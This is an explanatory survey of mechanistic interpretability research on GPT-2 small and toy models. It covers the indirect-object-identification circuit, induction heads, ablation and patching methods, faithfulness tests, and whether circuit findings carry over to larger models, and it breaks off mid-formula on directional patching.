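# Circuits and internal representations found in GPT-2-scale and toy models, and whether they hold in larger models

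## The models, the tools and what counts as confirmation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal values, which steps turn an input into an output. Nobody writes these steps down, because training sets the weights automatically. Researchers usually explain a particular behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that they claim produces the behaviour.

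Four papers gave the field many of its standard examples. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113 does so using trigonometry. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found a representation of the board inside a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented evidence that a larger GPT-2 recalls facts in particular middle layers.

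All of these models are tiny compared with the ones companies now sell. Whether the findings hold in larger models depends partly on what counts as holding, which is easier to define once the parts of the model and the researchers' tools have been explained.

### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one, which gives probabilities. Researchers often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 3 means that the model gives the right answer about 20 times the probability of the wrong one.

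Between tokens and logits, the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. At the start this vector is the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, combined with information about the token's position. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. A standard layer does so twice, first with its attention heads and then with its MLP layer. Writing h for the stream as it enters the layer:

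h′ = h + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out what this design makes possible. Since components only ever add to the stream, its final value is the embedding plus everything that every head and MLP layer wrote, and a researcher can ask how much each of them contributed to the logit of "Mary". (The answer is approximate. A rescaling step called layer normalisation depends on the whole vector at once.)

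Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current token, and a key vector and a value vector at that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position. The head then takes a weighted sum of the values and writes the result into the stream at the current token. Separate matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately. An MLP layer handles each position on its own. It maps the stream to a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function to each neuron and projects the result back. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them.

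### Induction heads

A head in a later layer can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. The best-known case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models with attention heads but no MLP layers. If [A][B] appeared earlier in the text, the induction head raises the logit of [B] when [A] appears again.

When a model reads "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches positions preceded by "cat", so the head attends to "sat" and copies it into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

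The rule works whatever A and B are, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorised word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) therefore tested for it by showing models a sequence of random tokens twice and looking for heads that raised the logit of the correct next token the second time. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In models of every size with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training. At about the same time, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text.

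Several later circuits contain induction heads, though not always in this role. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, their output helps signal that a name has already appeared.

### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation replaces a component's output and measures what the model loses. For example, researchers can set one head's output to zero and check whether GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above the other name. What an ablation removes depends on the replacement. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the identity of the name but still indicates that the head was carrying one.

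If ablating a component causes a large drop in performance, the model needs that component for the inputs tested. A small drop is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component, because other components can compensate. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that took over a function only after the usual heads were removed. Researchers also ablate everything except a proposed circuit and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, which is called its faithfulness.

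Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give a simple example. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal values, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's value with the stored one. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to tell the two prompts apart. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. A head that detects that the question is about capitals does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however important it is. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, is a version of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the sentence.

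Path patching intervenes only on chosen connections. For example, a researcher can give head B the output that head A would have produced for a sentence with different names, while the rest of the model still receives A's normal output. If the final answer changes, A matters to the task through its direct influence on B. Activation patching alone would show that A matters, but not through which connections. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to work backwards from the logits, identifying at each step the heads that fed those they had already found.

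A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the model's internal values, such as whether the current word is a noun, without interfering with the model. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from those values, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, even though the pond is not representing the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes several ways in which a successful probe can mislead. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it. Or the probe may be powerful enough to compute the property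 itself from other information in the activations.

Researchers can address some of this with controls, such as training the same probe on random labels or on an untrained network and comparing the results. When Li and colleagues tried an untrained network, their probes still predicted the Othello board better than chance, because random weights preserve some information about the moves. Only an intervention can settle whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues next edited the activations until the probe's output was a different board, then checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to match. Researchers can also delete the direction that the probe reads. If the model's behaviour suffers, the information mattered, but if nothing changes the result is ambiguous, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

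### Why researchers chose small models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a researcher can test all 144 heads one by one. It is also a real language model with public weights. Wang and colleagues wrote that earlier work had mostly either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes", and they chose GPT-2 small to close that gap. Outsiders could not have run the same experiments on the strongest models of the time because, as Millière and Buckner point out, companies do not release those weights, which leaves such work to the teams that train the models.

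Researchers who train their own toy model can also choose a task whose right answers they know completely. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add modulo 113, so Nanda and colleagues could check every one. In Othello, a short program computes the true board from the list of moves, which gives the probes an exact target, and there are far too many possible games for the model to memorise.

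| Work | Model | Authors' affiliations on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Redwood Research; UC Berkeley |
| Nanda and colleagues | Self-trained transformer: 1 layer, 4 heads | Independent; UC Berkeley |
| Li and colleagues | Self-trained Othello-GPT: 8 layers, 8 heads per layer | Harvard; MIT; Northeastern |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | MIT; Northeastern; Technion |

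No author on any of the four papers listed a large AI company as an affiliation, but the groups had links to one another and to industry. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-wrote both the name paper and the addition paper, and David Bau of Northeastern co-wrote both the Othello paper and the one on facts. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher by the time of the addition paper, had earlier co-written both of Anthropic's papers on induction heads. Those papers also set the strategy that much of this work follows, which is to start with the simplest models and hope that the patterns recur in bigger ones.

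### Why a finding in one model may not hold in another

The assumption that a circuit found in a small model also exists in larger ones needs justification. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that every circuit comes from a particular model with one architecture, one random set of starting weights and one training dataset. Changing any of the three could change the mechanism. Researchers also lack a representative sample of language models, because the available ones were built for particular commercial or research purposes. It is even unclear what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 of layer 3 in one model has no natural counterpart in another.

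Trott proposes specifying the respect in which two mechanisms correspond. They may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott suggests that only the shared function is strictly necessary for calling them the same.

Trott tested this on one of the easiest cases, heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The study covered four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds, and measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token at 16 points in training. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in every size, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their location was less consistent.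 In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The study measured only the heads' attention, not their contribution to predictions. Since location varies even among models from the same family with the same training data, a map of GPT-2 small's heads is a poor guide to where anything is in a model from another family.

Trott argues that someone would still have to say what makes two circuit maps alike even if automated tools soon find each new model's circuits from scratch, which some researchers would say removes the need for anything to carry over. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of universality. They see support for the idea that separately trained models might converge on the same algorithms and recurring patterns. The evidence that such models converge on the same internal representations is weaker,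 and recent work has found it fragile.

### Four levels of confirmation

When someone reports that a small-model finding "holds" in a larger model, the evidence may support any of four claims.

1. The method still works. Activation patching, say, again picks out a few components that move the answer. That is good news about the tool, but those components may be doing something quite different.
2. The same types of component appear. The larger model has heads that pass the behavioural test for induction heads, for instance, wherever they happen to sit.
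3. The same algorithm is at work. The components compute the same intermediate quantities and pass them on in the same order. Showing this takes interventions on the intermediate steps, because two different algorithms can give identical answers.
4. The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, ones that played no part in finding it, and that includes the model's mistakes. Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure: have people forecast what a model will do on unseen inputs, with and without the explanation, and compare their accuracy.

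The list runs roughly from weaker to stronger, but a result at one level does not guarantee the others. A model can contain the right algorithm and still behave unexpectedly because another mechanism outweighs it. A crude rule of thumb may predict a model's outputs well while being wrong about how the model produces them.

The evidence is uneven even for induction heads, the finding in this field that has carried over most widely to other models. The test with repeated random tokens works on large models and finds heads that pass it, so the method and the type of component both carry over. The algorithm is harder to confirm, because weights are much more complicated to analyse in large models. Olsson and colleagues reverse engineered it from the weights in two-layer models without MLP layers, but had to define the heads in large models by their behaviour. Their broadest claim was that induction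 heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but only correlations in large models.

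## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. The templates used both orders of the two names, so the model could not succeed by always choosing the name that came first.

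Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and the model ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of cases. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49%, because these sentences can also continue with words such as "the".

A three-step algorithm is enough to solve the task:

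1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

None of these steps refers to giving or receiving. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and argues that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Wang and colleagues claim that particular attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out the three steps. They found these heads by working backwards from the output.

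### The heads that output the name

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly favour "Mary" at that position. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

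The three helpful heads attend from "to" back to "Mary", giving that token 0.59 of their attention on average. They might detect the right answer, or they might only copy whichever name they attend to. To find out, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and passed it through each head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The same name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads copy any name they attend to, so they are called name mover heads. The choice between Mary and John therefore depends on what directs their attention.

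### What steers the name movers

The model has not yet reached the second "John" when it processes "Mary", so the name movers' keys at "Mary" were unlikely to hold the decisive information. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that change the name movers' queries at "to", and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The four heads attend from "to" to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

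An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers in two ways. It could pass on which name to avoid ("John"), which Wang and colleagues call the token signal. Or it could pass on which place in the sentence to avoid, whatever name stands there, which they call the position signal. In normal sentences the two always agree, so the researchers built sentences in which they don't. Replacing both names with random ones, for instance, keeps the position signal but makes the token signal useless. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John" inverts the position signal but leaves John as the repeated name. They then ran the original sentence with the S-inhibition heads' outputs taken from one of these altered sentences, and measured the logit difference:

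| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers come close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. With both signals inverted, the model scores "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it normally scores "Mary" above "John". The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

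Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal contains. Adding text at the start of the sentence barely changed the result (3.57 against 3.56), which rules out a simple count from the beginning. They suspected that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the signal using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In their account, the signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". When they preserved that order, the model kept 93% of its logit difference. The original swap of "Mary" and "John" changes both the distance and the order around "and", so it could not distinguish the two explanations.

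More recent evidence also suggests that the S-inhibition heads determine which name the model picks. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences that differ in which name is repeated and replaced head outputs at the last token of one sentence with those from the other. They called a set of heads sufficient if the swap made the model prefer the other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were sufficient, but no single head or pair among the model's 144 heads was. In five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, two heads were sufficient, so the size of the smallest sufficient set depends partly on chance during training.

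### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so earlier heads must already have written that position at the second "John". Wang and colleagues traced it to two groups of these earlier heads.

Duplicate token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Their output indicates that the name has appeared before, and where.

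Induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) get the same information less directly. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) mark "went" as preceded by "John", so the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". The S-inhibition heads then use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" was.

Patching these two groups with outputs from sentences whose position signal was altered reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Outputs from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These two groups therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may read the name from the second "John", since they already attend to it.

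The heads also behave as their labels suggest on other inputs. On random tokens repeated in the same order, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads that best matched the induction pattern. But Wang and colleagues did not work out from the weights how the duplicate token heads copy a position, or how an induction head's output encodes a position. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

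Each label describes only one of a head's jobs. Kissane and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. Head 9.9 is called a name mover because of what it does in sentences like these, but it may have other roles elsewhere.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

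McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love", because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to whichever earlier word the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When they deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. The suppression usually prevents errors, but in the name task the model is about to repeat the right name, so the head lowers that name's logit, though not enough to change the model's choice.

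McDougall and colleagues showed that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which partly supports the hedging idea. They caution that the effect on confidence may be a side effect of suppressing repetition rather than the reason the head exists.

### Backup heads

The circuit has several copies of most types of head. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last three layers had begun to write the right name.

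Wang and colleagues classed eight of these as backup name mover heads, using an admittedly arbitrary effect-size cut-off of 2%. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and one mostly copies "John". The eighth attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John".

The name movers produce most of the answer when the model runs normally, but removing them does little damage because other parts of the model compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a test that measured only the damage from removal would make the name movers look almost irrelevant.

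Wang and colleagues suggested that the model has backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found that several model families compensate for the removal of a single head on ordinary text, though the repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up whatever is left, including the other heads' contributions to the right answer.

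In the name task, much of the repair comes from the two negative heads. Once the name movers stop writing "Mary", head 10.7 has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this reduced suppression by the negative heads. The backup heads instead copy "Mary" themselves. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so their attention to "Mary" increases when the name movers stop.

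Both mechanisms suggest that the "backup" is active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by turning the name movers down gradually instead of deleting them. They moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 step by step from their values on the actual sentence (λ = 1) to their values on the same sentence with the names exchanged (λ = −1), and measured each later head's contribution E to the right answer. If a head switches on only in an emergency, E should stay flat and then jump. A head that always leans against the name movers should instead give a straight line with a negative slope:

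E(λ) = own + γλ, with γ < 0

Here "own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint, where the name movers favour neither name. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed such a line, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope (−0.89), about seven times as steep as the next. One of the seven, head 10.0, is itself a name mover, and it contributed more as the other two name movers contributed less.

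Ahmad and colleagues conclude that deleting the name movers releases an existing opposition. At least for the heads that fit, this is a better explanation than heads held in reserve, and it removes some of the mystery about why training would produce spare heads that are never used. It is less certain that the relationship is exactly linear. The held-out test steps lay between fitted steps, so other smooth curves might work as well, and two of the seven heads no longer qualify if the unmodified run is left out of the fit.

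### Three tests for a circuit

The circuit contains 26 heads in the first preprint, which Wang and colleagues posted in November 2022. The baseline of 3.56 and the head list and test results below come from that version. The abstracts for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop and for the version published at ICLR in 2023 give the number as 28, still in seven classes.

| Type | Heads in the first preprint | Active at | Mainly attends to |
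|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

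To test whether these heads account for the behaviour, Wang and colleagues defined a score F. For the full model M, F(M) is the average logit difference over the test sentences, which is 3.56. For a circuit C, F(C) is the same average with every head outside C ablated. They ablated heads at each token position separately, so a head counts as part of the circuit only at the position where it performs its function. Counted this way, the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

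**Faithfulness** here compares the two scores:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. F averages over sentences, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small gap does not guarantee a good match on each sentence.

The 87% also depends on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running but the circuit does not explain. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference between the two names. Knocking out all the others together brought the logit difference to −1.1, although knocking out any one of them had little effect. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads move information between words, but explains little of what happens to that information at each word.

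**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each solve the task. Either one would pass the faithfulness test alone, but knocking it out of the full model would do no harm, because the other would still work. A complete circuit should therefore respond to damage in the same way as the full model. For every set K of components in the circuit,

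|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small,

where "\ K" means "with K knocked out". Wang and colleagues call this quantity the incompleteness score. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets of heads, so they could only sample. When they chose K at random, or removed a whole class of heads at once, the scores were low. They then built up K one component at a time, adding at each step whichever of a few random candidates changed the circuit's score the most. This search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire normal logit difference.

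Damaging some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the full model very differently, which means that the model has some relevant components outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues learned little from these sets about what those components are. They could not interpret one set, which combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

**Minimality** asks whether every component in the circuit is needed. For each component v there should be some set K of other components for which

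|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The set K matters because a backup head has no visible effect until the heads it backs up are removed. For example, knocking out all four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. Every head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. Two of the backup heads only just met this threshold, raising the circuit's logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

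This test is lenient because it requires only a change, in either direction, for a set K that the researchers choose. Head 9.6 passed because removing it, with the other two name movers already gone, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, a change in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive 13-head circuit, which omits the negative and backup heads and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. It scored better than the full 26-head circuit on faithfulness, with a gap of only 0.1, but much worse under random knockouts, which showed it was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly under the step-by-step search.

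### Predicting a mistake

If GPT-2 small picks the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should make it choose wrong more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice.

The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these cases, against 0.7% for the normal sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The extra sentence alone did not cause the errors, since the error rate was only 0.4%, slightly lower than normal, when that sentence mentioned John instead of Mary.

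This result supports the explanation, because it predicted a particular kind of error and the control rules out the most obvious alternative. The evidence is limited because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. The prediction was also only partly right. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm discards both names and has nothing left to output, yet GPT-2 small still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. In these sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis did not cover. Later researchers tested the circuit on new sentence forms to find out what the model does instead of following the algorithm.

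## Does the name circuit explain GPT-2 small on other sentences?

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on sentences that repeat both names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) also tested the circuit on such sentences. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives the drink. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice.

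Taken literally, the algorithm gives no answer for either variant. Nainani and colleagues read it as suppressing whichever name repeats most, which would make "John" the answer in the longer variant. Neither reading matches the average logit differences they measured on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
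| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each repetition, but even a logit difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" more than three times as probable as "John". The circuit's preference hardly weakens, so the circuit does much better than the model it is meant to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original sentences only "John" repeats, so the circuit's only path into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The new sentences repeat "Mary" too, but the test ablates everything outside the circuit, which removes the information that "Mary" repeats. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about "John" alone, which lets the circuit get the right answer without having to handle two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the second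 mention of the subject.

The heads' attention fits this account. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" in both the full model and the circuit, which may be why the full model still tends to get the answer right.

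To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original path-patching search on the new sentences. They found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new ones. They then restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads. With "Mary" appearing twice, this moved the circuit's logit difference from 29% above the full model's to 23% below it, only a slightly closer match. Restoring twenty connections for the longer variant improved the match much more, moving the circuit from 159% above to about a fifth below.

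The model therefore uses the same heads on these sentences, but not the same algorithm. It is still unclear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the selection happens in this head, but they left the details to later work.

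### What a faithfulness score depends on

Ablation can also distort a circuit's score on the original sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the name circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from ablating whole heads, although they describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, also lowered them, at least when whole heads were ablated.

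The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but differs greatly from it on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

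Miller and colleagues argue that the claim being tested settles some of the choices between these methods (if the circuit is made of connections, then connections should be ablated), but that other choices change what the circuit has to explain. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the true algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that value with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

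Wang and colleagues' ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the name circuit explains only which name GPT-2 small picks, given that it is going to output one.

### One task, possibly several mechanisms

A faithfulness score also depends on the prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit is consistently more faithful when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary") than when it comes second. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt the model gets right, and these circuits cluster by prompt format. In GPT-2, the two name orders share many internal signals but differ in parts of the algorithm.

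In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They varied the name task, for example by adding a third person or replacing the names with single letters, and used an automated method to find a circuit for each version. They then ran each circuit on a related version and counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than that version's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. They tested seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. Circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs and in neither direction for the other.

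One-way transfer is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder version may contain the circuit for an easier one. The criterion also counts a small but detectable shortfall the same as a collapse. The result is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model uses the same heads for several sentence forms, since the connections between those heads can differ from one form to another.

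Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can score well on a set of prompts even when the model doesn't use a single mechanism for all of them. They ran the automated method on an even mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained pieces of both mechanisms. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then looking for a circuit in each group. In the name task, this grouping cleanly separated the versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction.

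### Why one audit found 79.7% accuracy

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of 300 name prompts right. The paper presents this as in line with the original results, but Wang and colleagues' figure was 99.3%. The two numbers measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted how often the right name scored higher than the wrong one, as did He and colleagues. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate its most probable continuation and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. If GPT-2 small continues with "the", it fails their test, even if it scores "Mary" far above "John".

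Most of the failures were on prompts where John gives "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model may often have been continuing with something like "the car" or "the house" rather than choosing the wrong person.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the model for internal signs of failure. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the residual stream at layer 8 into 24,576 features, then compared failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failures. This suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys and that the confusion disrupted the choice of name.

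The paper's own checks did not support this explanation. With the feature removed from the residual stream, the model got 2 of the 45 prompts right, compared with 3 before. A classifier predicted failure just as well from the raw residual stream as from the 100 strongest features. When the prompts were regenerated with other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, but a different feature ranked first in all four new runs. The feature seems to indicate that the word "keys" is present, but not to cause the failures on its own.

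The audit combines whether the model outputs a name at all with which name it outputs. The name circuit addresses only the second, so this result doesn't contradict it. But someone who knew the circuit perfectly would still mispredict what GPT-2 small writes after "John gave the keys to".

### A patch through an unused direction

The experiments on the original circuit patched whole heads or layers. To locate a single piece of information, such as which of the two names came first, researchers can patch just one direction within a component's activations. For a direction v of length 1, patching from sentence A into sentence B gives

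new activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

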